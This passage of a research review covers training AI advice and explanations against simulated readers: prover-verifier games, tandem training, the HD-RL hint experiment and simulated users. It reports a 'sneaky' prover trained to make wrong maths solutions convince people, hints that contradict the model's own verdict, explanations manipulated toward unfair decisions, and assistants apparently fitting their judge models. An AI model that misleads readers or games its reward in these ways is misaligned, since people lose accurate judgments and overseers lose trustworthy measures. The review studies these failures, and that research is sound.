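Untrained advice also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on a tax benchmark, from 64.8% to 52.0%. Training the adviser raised accuracy to 76.8%, and the same adviser raised the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 cases, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the stronger reader gained less. On a measure of similarity to a reference translation, the adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. On a standard set of maths problems, the adviser made no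 significant difference, and Asawa and colleagues think it had nothing useful to add there.

Training used inexpensive models as readers because expensive ones would have exceeded the budget. A modest run with 200 examples, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per example needs 32,000 calls to the reader. With a frontier model, those calls would cost thousands of dollars, by the paper's estimate.

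Asawa and colleagues found that training the reader directly improved its score more than training an adviser for it. They tested both methods on the Kalamang task, using a reader with open weights. The reader scored 31.2 initially, 39.0 with a trained adviser and 42.4 after direct training, so advice achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Asawa and colleagues also tested whether an adviser could learn what individual users want. They invented five users, each with a preferred length for book and film reviews, and gave the adviser only the user's name. The reward was 1 for a review of exactly the preferred length and fell as the review got longer or shorter than that. One user, Matei, wanted ten words. The untrained adviser described him as liking detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words, while the trained one recommended eight to ten. The average reward reached 0.94.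 However, each user's preference was a single number, so the adviser only had to find it by trial and error. Real users' preferences don't come with a formula for scoring them, and a developer who writes one has to guess what it should contain.

Together with CADDIE, these experiments show that developers can train advice from outcomes when its reader takes little compute to run. The experiments also had the advantage that a program could check the final result of nearly every task. They do not show whether any such reader is enough like a person to replace one in training.

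### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers have tried to make AI systems easier for people to follow by training them with weaker models, on the assumption that a weaker model and a person will struggle with some of the same things. The idea began in chess, where Hamade and colleagues trained programs in 2024 to win alongside a weaker chess engine. These programs did better with such partners than an AlphaZero-based engine that was stronger at ordinary chess.

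*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to written reasoning. A "senior" model, which learns, and a frozen "junior" model write each solution together, and the training program picks one of them at random to write each new word. Training makes joint solutions that reach the right answer more likely. The senior does well only if it writes text that the junior can continue without going wrong. West and colleagues call this property handoff robustness and use it as their definition of intelligibility, so nobody has to specify what clear writing looks like.

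They tested the method on school maths problems. The senior had learned to write its arithmetic in a notation with double angle brackets, which the junior did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's answers using this notation fell from 99% to 0%. Its accuracy working alone fell from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the junior. When the researchers trained the senior without a partner, the notation stayed at 99%, but accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%. The partner therefore caused the change in style, while the simple learning method probably caused the loss of accuracy.

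In other runs, the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior still received its questions in English, but within 80 updates it was answering in the junior's language. Its answers had become more intelligible by the method's definition, though an English-speaking user could no longer read them. The method makes text suitable for the training partner, so it helps people only to the extent that the partner resembles them. West and colleagues did not test it on people.

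*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to competition maths and long chains of reasoning. The senior and junior started as identical copies of Qwen3-4B, so the gap between them opened only as the senior learned. Jiao and colleagues kept the handoffs at word boundaries because, if handoffs happened only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never ending its sentence.

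For the test, the two models took turns writing whole steps of reasoning. The scores are the percentage of problems solved at least once in four attempts:

| | Ordinary training | Tandem training |
|---|---|---|
| Senior alone | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| Senior and junior taking turns | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Share of solo score retained | 94.3% | 99.8% |

Tandem training thus let the senior and junior together keep almost all of the senior's solo score, while lowering that score only slightly. Joint accuracy improved by only 2.3 percentage points, though statistical tests on three of the four benchmarks suggest that the gain was not due to chance. Training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8. A direct penalty for drifting from the junior's wording worked less well. When the penalty was strong enough to raise retention to 98.0%, the senior's solo score fell to 50.2%.

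Jiao and colleagues caution that the pair can succeed without the junior understanding the senior's reasoning. The junior might correct the senior's mistakes, handle a separate part of the problem or solve it partly on its own. If the junior ignored a confusing half-page and started again, the pair could still earn the full reward, even though a person who did the same would have gained nothing from the half-page. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but they say that language models good enough for this do not yet exist.

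### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did test their results on people in an earlier project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They started from a side effect of training on verifiable rewards. When they trained a model only to reach correct answers to school maths problems, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging correctness.

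The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays an assigned role, either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover gets the highest reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky prover gets it for a convincing incorrect one. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, which makes it harder to fool.

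Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. This is evidence that training with a model standing in for human readers can produce text that helps people, and the result surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The verifier had no training on how people read, but it apparently had trouble with some of the same features of a solution that people do. By the end, though, the solutions were only about as easy to judge as the original model's, so the benefit of the game was limited to preventing a loss of clarity while accuracy improved. The contractors also only had to check someone else's solution, which is simpler than making a decision of their own.

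The prover also remained less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid this gap by training one model to solve the problem and a second to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and it produced accurate but hard-to-read solutions with one as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. But if the verifier's size does matter, a developer would have to test on people to find a verifier that is a good stand-in for them.

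Sneaky solutions became more convincing to people as well. In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, contractors caught fewer errors in solutions from later rounds. Training rewarded both the helpful and the sneaky prover for convincing the verifier, and only the known answers to the maths problems pushed the helpful prover towards correct solutions. When the researchers removed that check and rewarded a prover solely for convincing the verifier, its accuracy could fall below 20% if the verifier was a small one from the early rounds.

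## Explanations trained against a model of human decisions

The verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game helped human readers even though it was never trained on how people read. Shu and colleagues instead fitted their simulated reader to real human decisions, trained a model to write advice for it, and then tested the advice on people. Their method, HD-RL, is the most direct test so far of whether a decision predictor can supply the missing reward.

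The main task was to decide whether a person or an AI system had written a short social-media post. The true answer is known for every post, so the predictor only has to predict the human response. People are also bad at the task, which leaves plenty of room for advice to help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

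### From volunteers' guesses to a reward

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new one of similar length from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real Reddit user. The researchers split the resulting 4,520 texts into 2,712 for collecting human decisions, 1,130 for training and 678 for the final test.

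For each text in the first group, three commercial models wrote lists of hints, which the paper calls explanations. Each list had two to six bullet points that began with "Look for" and gave no verdict. The models' instructions included a sample list with hints to look for em dashes and paragraphs of consistent length. The researchers chose this format so that readers would not anchor on a machine's answer. They kept the two most different lists for each text.

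Over four months, 2,452 unpaid visitors to a research website made 21,263 decisions. On each turn, a visitor read a post and one list of hints, chose "human" or "AI", and then learned the right answer. Visitors were right 51.3% of the time overall, with 61.2% accuracy on human posts and 41.2% on AI posts. They did better on human posts only because they answered "human" about 60% of the time, whoever had written the post.

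Each list of hints had about four readers, too few to measure its effect separately, so the predictor has to find patterns across all the lists. A frozen language model, Qwen 3.6, converts a text and its hints into 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each use those numbers to estimate the probability that a reader will answer "AI", and the predictor averages the five estimates. Only the small networks learned from the volunteers' decisions, because a whole language model might have memorised so few.

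Shu and colleagues tested the predictor on new texts using log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. The predictor scored 0.57. A version given the text without the hints scored 0.67, about the same as always predicting a 60% chance of "human". As far as the predictor could detect, the volunteers' answers depended on the hints and hardly at all on the text.

Training requires the predictor to compare different hints for the same text, which is a harder test. Given two lists of hints, it picked the one whose readers were more accurate 64.1% of the time, with ties counted as half correct. When the two groups' accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points, it was right 72.4% of the time. Some of the misses are probably due to noise in the data, since four readers are too few to show reliably which list is better.

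Another copy of Qwen 3.6 then learned to write lists of hints. It wrote eight lists for each training text, and for each list the predictor estimated q, the probability that someone reading it would decide correctly. Because decisions were scored only as right or wrong, q is also the expected utility of the decision. The reward was the logarithm of q, minus small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how the eight lists rank, but it puts more weight on avoiding very misleading ones. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.13. Over three passes through the texts, GRPO made the better lists more likely.

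The reward depended on who had written each text, but the model did not have that information when it wrote its hints. To get a high reward, it had to infer the author and choose hints that would lead a reader to the same conclusion.

### What happened when people read the hints

The final test randomly assigned 1,277 people from the same audience to seven conditions and collected 14,789 decisions. One group read the texts alone. Two groups read hints from an untrained Qwen 3.6, either with a plain prompt or with examples of hints that had helped or misled the earlier volunteers. The other four read hints from versions of the model trained on different rewards. The estimates below adjust for differences between participants and between texts:

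| Source of the hints | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Same method, with a language model's decisions in place of people's | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Verifiable reward for the model's own verdict | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Human preferences between hints | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Untrained, with examples | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
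| Untrained | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| No hints | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

HD-RL beat the next-best condition by 8.6 points, far more than chance would explain. It also raised accuracy on both human and AI posts. Hints that simply made people readier to answer "AI" would have raised accuracy on AI posts and lowered it on human posts. The untrained hints had roughly the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 4.9 points on human posts and lowering it by 3.0 on AI posts.

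Training on preferences used almost as much human effort as HD-RL, with 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people. People preferred the resulting hints to those of the commercial models 62.2% of the time, but the hints did little to improve their decisions, because the preferences used for training contained almost no information about who had written a text. When two lists for an AI-written text pointed in opposite directions, people preferred the one that pointed to AI only 50.8% of the time. They tended to prefer longer lists, choosing the longer one 58.7% of the time when the difference was more than 50 words.

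With the verifiable reward, the model wrote hints and then a verdict, and a program scored only the verdict, so the hints did not have to agree with it. The verdicts became 85.6% accurate. Half the texts were AI-written, so the model must have been right about at least 71% of those, even if it never misjudged a human post. But when GPT-5.4 classified the hints without seeing the texts, it found that fewer than 40% of those for AI-written texts pointed to AI. The model therefore seems to have listed signs of a human author and then correctly answered "AI" for at least about three in ten AI-written texts.

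The website did not run all seven conditions at the same time, so random assignment could not rule out changes in the audience between periods. Such changes would have to be large to explain HD-RL's lead, because the other six conditions all fell within five points of one another.

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They fitted a new predictor to 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people. They then trained on 500 speeches and tested the hints on 300 others with 480 participants. Participants' accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model given examples, and 61.7% with hints from HD-RL. This second experiment did not test the other rewards, so it supports HD-RL's advantage over prompting but not over other kinds of training.

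### Why a language model could not replace the volunteers

The second-best condition in the main experiment differed from HD-RL only in the source of the decisions. Shu and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 judge the same texts with the same hints, then fitted a predictor to 21,263 of its answers. If this had worked as well as HD-RL, developers could have trained advice without any human data. People scored 55.2% with the resulting hints, 4 percentage points more than with untrained ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

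The language model was too good at the task, answering correctly 76.4% of the time when people managed 51.3%. On AI-written texts, it scored 66.4% and people scored 41.2%. Shu and colleagues suggest that it could already recognise AI writing. If so, misleading hints would have reduced its accuracy only a little, and training would have done little to remove hints that mislead people. The finished hints fit this explanation, since fewer than 40% of those for AI-written texts pointed to AI.

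The usual check on a predictor would not have revealed the problem. The predictor fitted to the language model's answers had a log loss of 0.15, compared with 0.57 for the one fitted to people's answers, but its low loss showed only that it predicted the language model well, not that it predicted people.

This failure came from a very simple role-played simulator. The prompt asked the model to evaluate the text, consider the hints and answer in one word. It did not describe an ordinary website visitor or ask for the mistakes such a visitor would make. A more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap. Some people, however, do resemble the language model. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing can identify AI-generated articles with high accuracy. A predictor fitted to a general audience would probably underestimate them and reward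 hints they don't need.

### Predicted and actual accuracy

The human-data predictor was also wrong about people, though less so. Shu and colleagues applied it to the hints from all four trained models and compared its predictions with what readers did. These are raw percentages of correct decisions, so they differ slightly from the adjusted ones above:

| Source of the hints | Predicted | Actual |
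|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Language model's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Verifiable reward | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Human preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The predictor overestimated the effect only of hints that training had selected for their high predicted scores. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable, because the highest-scoring of eight lists will often be one whose effect the predictor exaggerates, and training makes more lists like it. This looks like mild over-optimization, since people still improved a great deal over reading the text alone, but by a little under two-thirds of the predicted amount.

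Selection can't fully explain the predictor's error, since it was also 6.3 points too low for the verifiable-reward hints, which nobody had trained against it. The predictor had learned from hints by commercial models and seems to be less reliable on any unfamiliar style. The paper describes the predictions as close to the real responses, with an average error of 4.5 points across the four conditions and two kinds of text. That average is accurate, but the error was 8.7 points for HD-RL's hints on AI-written texts, where most of the method's advantage lay.

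Even with the best hints, people scored far below the 85.6% that the model trained on the verifiable reward achieved alone. Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask that model for its verdict. HD-RL's format does not allow verdicts, but a model that can usually identify who wrote a text can easily get around this restriction.

### Better judgment or a disguised verdict

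One test text is an AI-written post from a supposed student who has to build a computer processor and insists they don't want anyone else to do the work. The HD-RL hints quote that statement as an example of the "carefully balanced disclaimers" readers should look for. The hints trained on a language model's decisions quote it as an example of "clear boundaries regarding academic integrity". Because the first phrase suggests a machine and the second a conscientious student, a reader could infer the intended answer from the hint's wording without considering the post.

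The HD-RL hints for AI-written texts pointed to AI in 81.4% of cases. GPT-5.4 could classify the hints without seeing the texts, so the wording must reveal which answer each hint favors. The result may simply reflect readers following the model's own verdict on who wrote the text, which is implicit in its description. This is an inference that Shu and colleagues did not test, but several of their figures support it.

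The clearest support comes from the initial decisions on AI-written texts. Readers were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to AI and 37.3% of the time when they pointed to a human. Suppose HD-RL changed nothing except how often the hints pointed each way. Accuracy on AI-written texts should then be:

0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%

The observed figure was 60.8%, so the change in direction is enough to explain the whole result on these texts, even if the new hints taught readers nothing. The earlier finding that the volunteers' answers could hardly be predicted from the text alone also supports this explanation.

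Hints that usually lean the right way could also come from a good teacher, since honest evidence about an AI-written text ought to point to AI. Some HD-RL hints clearly direct readers to real evidence. The hints for a business graduate's post quote the garbled phrase "and there any business related certifications/courses". Readers can check this slip, and a careful AI rewrite would be less likely to contain it. The hints for the student's post point out that it mentions the technical task without any concrete detail, which is true and possibly useful.

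The two readings differ in how people respond when the hints are wrong. In a hypothetical example, two groups read AI-written texts with HD-RL hints. The first group follows the hints 67% of the time, whichever way they point. The second follows only 62% of the hints that point to AI but rejects 55% of those that wrongly point to a human. Both groups would be right about 61% of the time, but only the second is judging the hints.

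In the initial data, people looked more like the first group. On AI-written texts, they followed the hints 65.3% of the time when the hints were right and 62.7% when they were wrong. These figures are not decisive, because people leaned towards answering "human" anyway, which inflates the second figure, and the texts that received AI-pointing hints may have looked more artificial to begin with. Guo and colleagues proposed separating how often people follow advice too much from how often they follow it on the wrong occasions. This would help, but it requires each person's own answer before they see the advice, and the volunteers answered only once.

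A better experiment would use two equally polished lists of evidence for each text, one pointing to AI and one to a human, and assign them at random. If people are judging the evidence, they should reject the wrong list noticeably more often than the right one. If they are following the list's verdict, they should accept both about equally often, after allowing for their general lean towards "human".

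*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives a useful example of how to analyse such data. Its participants judged used-car prices with advice that the researchers had fixed to be correct in exactly 75% of cases. With the most detailed display, participants accepted correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often than with the plainest display, but rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. They lost 0.88 points for each point gained, close to the one-for-one loss expected if people simply agreed more often. Overall accuracy rose by 5 points, which on its own would have looked like better judgment.

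Another test would show people the hints without the text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes what an explanation reveals about the answer by itself from what a reader can still gain from the case. In its chest X-ray example, four common kinds of explanation revealed little by themselves, so a doctor would still need the image. HD-RL's hints may reveal most of the answer by themselves, since anyone who followed their direction without reading the text would correctly judge 81.4% of AI-written texts. If people did as well without the text as with it, they probably aren't using the hints to examine it.

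Neither test would show whether readers had learned anything lasting. Developers could check that by testing readers again without the hints. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, gave them help from a simulated AI system, and later tested them on the same nutritional fact without help. A recommendation with an explanation improved the assisted answers but not the later ones. An explanation alone, such as the fact that avocados contain a lot of fat, improved both. Every participant got each kind of help, on different facts. On a scale where 1 means correcting every earlier mistake, they later scored 0.34 on facts for which they had received only explanations and 0.14 on facts for which they had been told only whether they were right. A second sample gave the same result.

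This is good evidence for withholding the verdict, as HD-RL does. But the simulated system was always right, and its explanations stated facts that apply to other meals. "Carefully balanced disclaimers" describes one post, and readers may not be able to apply it to others.

People can learn to recognise AI writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a human had written. Those who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair. The 65.1% is not directly comparable with HD-RL's 63.8%, because choosing between two texts is easier than judging one and the AI texts came from the older GPT-4o. Still, feedback without hints is the obvious alternative to a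 tool meant to improve judgment. In Shu and colleagues' final test, accuracy did not measurably change with practice across the seven conditions.

The distinction matters most when the model is wrong or its developer has other aims. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used a predictor of human decisions to adjust the explanations shown with AI recommendations, and people became more accurate in three of four tasks. When they instead targeted discriminatory decisions, the same technique made people's decisions less fair, yet people rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones. Readers who can judge the evidence are better protected against a bad target than readers who follow a disguised verdict.

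### How much human data the predictor saved

For a single training run with one reader per list, the predictor saved very little human effort. During training, it scored 1,130 texts × 8 lists × 3 passes = 27,120 lists of hints. Showing each list to one person would have required only 28% more decisions than the 21,263 that Shu and colleagues collected to build the predictor. For the speech task, the same settings would produce 12,000 lists from 500 training speeches, about 3% more than the 11,615 decisions collected.

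The saving is larger if each hint needs more than one reader. For hints that give readers a 60% chance of being right, averaging ten readers reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.49 to 0.15 but raises the total to 271,200 decisions, almost 13 times what the researchers collected. Collecting that many would take more than four years at the rate the volunteers arrived. But training may not need ten readers per hint. The critics trained with CADDIE improved with only one noisy result per piece of advice, and the noise from single human readers might average out in the same way.

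Reusing the predictor is the more dependable source of savings. Developers rarely train a model only once, and five runs with different settings would need 135,600 live decisions even with one reader per list, while the same predictor could score all five. The predictor also returns each score immediately, whereas a single run with live readers would have taken about five months. But after one run of training against the predictor, its scores were already 7.5 points too high. Developers who kept training against it would need to collect new decisions on the new hints, and each round would reduce the savings.

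## How closely simulated users match people, and whether training gains carry over

HD-RL's predictor never had to hold a conversation, because each volunteer read one list of hints and gave one answer. But with most advice tools, people describe a problem to a chatbot, answer its questions, object, and drift off the subject before they decide anything. Training such a chatbot requires a simulated user that can write the person's side of the conversation.

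Researchers test simulated users either by comparing their behaviour with people's, which measures likeness, or by training an assistant with them and then trying it on people, which measures transfer. A simulator can do well on one test and badly on the other. A simulated patient that rambles and misspells words like a real one, but always follows advice, would look lifelike but teach a chatbot nothing about patients who hesitate. One that is stiff and over-polite but answers accurately could still train a chatbot to ask about the right symptoms.

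### The student who understands everything

In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) illustrate the problem with role-played simulators using the example of a model playing a beginner in linear algebra. The model understands every explanation immediately. It may correct a subtle mistake in the tutor's explanation, and it will go on to prove a graduate-level theorem.

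A tutor can't learn to explain from such a student. If the tutor writes one explanation that 70% of real beginners would follow and another that only 20% would, the simulated student follows both. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the clearer one.

Lin and Tomlin describe four other mismatches. Language models remember the whole conversation, so an assistant trained with them doesn't learn to be brief or to break up a long answer. They are also too cooperative. A simulated patient recites its age and every symptom in its instructions, whereas real patients forget or hide things, and part of a doctor's skill is drawing these out. Good reasons don't change simulated users' beliefs the way they change people's. Finally, simulated users have no stake in the outcome. A model told to buy a good first espresso machine accepts any reasonable suggestion, while a person who will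 have to clean the machine every week keeps asking about alternatives.

They argue that writing rules by hand, such as telling the simulated patient to withhold a symptom until the doctor asks about it, is hardly better than telling the doctor to ask more questions. They also don't expect much from a smaller, less capable model, because its limitations differ from a person's. But they suggest that a simulator may not need to match people fully if it reproduces the behaviours that matter for a particular task.

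Their essay argues from examples, and some of these faults may fade as models improve. Measurements from 2026 confirm the eagerness, at least.

### Customers, coders and writers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with people. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline and retail requests using a database and company policies. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three separate groups covering every task. They then ran the same tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent, using 31 simulators to play the customers.

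They combined the results into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: communication style, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each behaviour they counted, the score is:

match = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a match score of 48. Short messages made up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a match score of 7. The other two parts compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it afterwards.

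The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number in one message, whereas a person might mention only a return. They were also less likely than people to accuse the agent of anything when the conversation went badly. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

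The index gives style as much weight as outcomes, but a simulator can match people much better on one than on the other. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. But when Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level, the average gap between GPT-4o and people was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 between groups of people. GPT-4o may therefore be close enough to people for estimating how often an agent will succeed, but probably not for training one to handle curt or angry customers.

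Simulated ratings were less reliable. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than participants did, by over half the width of the scale, and overstated how willing people would be to use the agent again. It was slightly too strict about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who used the first two ratings as a reward would be training on an inflated measure of how the conversation felt.

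The benchmark's automatic check also disagreed with participants, who considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither the check nor the participants' ratings are fully reliable, since other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards, and a customer can be satisfied with a booking that breaks the rules. But a program that checks a database can evidently miss much of what a customer would call success.

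Rewriting GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect the researchers' findings did not fix the simulator. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Average rates can hide a lack of variety. A simulator could match people's average politeness by being mildly polite every time, though some real users are effusive and others curt. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared how behaviour is distributed across real and simulated users. They sampled 5,000 coding and writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats between people and AI assistants. They gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, which held new conversations with a fixed assistant. A language model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation,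 and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

If simulated users behave like real ones, each cluster should contain the same share of each group. The researchers measured the mismatch with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. If half of real users make vague requests and only a tenth of simulated ones do, the divergence across those two clusters is about 0.10 with natural logarithms. Two samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, a fine-tuned simulator called UserLM-8b had the lowest divergence, 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The next best was again Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.466.

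When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to people, because the simulated and real conversations shared topics and vocabulary. In a check of the clusters, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. The rankings also changed little when the researchers used other clustering methods. Larger models were not consistently better. For example, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was closer to people than its 70-billion-parameter one. A mix of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

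The two studies got very different results for fine-tuned simulators. HumanLM-opinion practically tied for first place on coding but scored 46.9 on the customer-service index, far below every general model in Zhou and colleagues' main results. UserLM-8b, the closest to people on writing, scored 62.0 on that index and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute these scores to small models' difficulty following complicated instructions. A simulator's likeness to people on one task is therefore poor evidence of its likeness on another, and a developer who wants a simulated patient would have to measure how closely it matches real patients.

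### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tested language models on medical decisions, both alone and with people using them. The possible courses of action were on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the whole scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People without a language model, who mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge, were better at naming conditions than people with one and about as good at choosing what to do.

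In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the person's answer. The larger loss therefore came after the model had already mentioned something useful. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 38.7% were right, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

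The earlier loss had several causes. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant seems to have held back details on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted them. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

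Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The chatbots scored better with simulated patients than with people, and the simulated results varied less than the real ones and were only weakly correlated with them. A constant overestimate would not affect GRPO's advantages, but if simulated and real patients struggle with different cases, the relative scores are wrong too. The correlation was across scenarios and chatbots, not across drafts of the same advice, so it is only indirect evidence about training. It is still discouraging, because two pieces of medical advice can differ much more subtly than these scenarios did.

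### Changing only the simulator

None of these comparisons involved training. The experiment most directly relevant to transfer is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators and kept everything else the same.

All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-playing version gave the model a goal, such as making a text more concise, and told it to act as a user. A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third added a personality, such as impatience. The fourth simulator was fine-tuned on messages that people wrote in WildChat. Each simulated conversation ran for up to five exchanges. Two language models then scored the assistant from 0 to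 10. They could see the user's goal, but the assistant could not. The average score was the reward for training the assistant with GRPO.

The researchers tested the results in three ways. They paired each assistant with simulators it had not met in training. They also ran WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, on which other language models compared the assistants using checklists. Finally, 283 people took part in a writing study. Each chose a topic for a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and wrote it over at least five turns with two assistants side by side, picking the better reply each time. The simulator scores below are out of 100:

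| Simulator used in training | Score with plain role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator | WildBench wins against untrained assistant | Wins with people against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player with personality | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
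| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant, whose win rate had a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear improvement, with an interval of 54.3% to 61.8%, and that assistant also beat the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time. In the previous section's experiment, Shu and colleagues' hints likewise helped people far more when the predictor had learned from human decisions than from a language model's.

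On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of checklist items, and there was no detectable difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that answers in maths and coding depend mostly on problem-solving ability, which talking to a more realistic user doesn't improve. When the assistants talked to the fine-tuned simulator, their scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-player.

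Larger models helped only fine-tuned simulators. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, so nearly all of the gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion. With role-playing simulators that had personalities, newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 60.0% and 63.3%, compared with 61.3% for the original model, all within the margin of error. A stronger role-playing model presumably writes more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model can learn more of the variety in real messages.

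Suh and colleagues propose testing an assistant with simulators it was not trained with, as a cheap substitute for testing it on people. Their figures support this only in part. These simulators did identify the better of the two trained assistants. But the role-play-trained assistant also gained 12 points over the untrained one when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator, while people saw no improvement. The comparison is rough because the simulated conversations covered many kinds of request and people did only writing tasks. Still, the same two language models supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those models score highly, and a more realistic simulator would not fix that.

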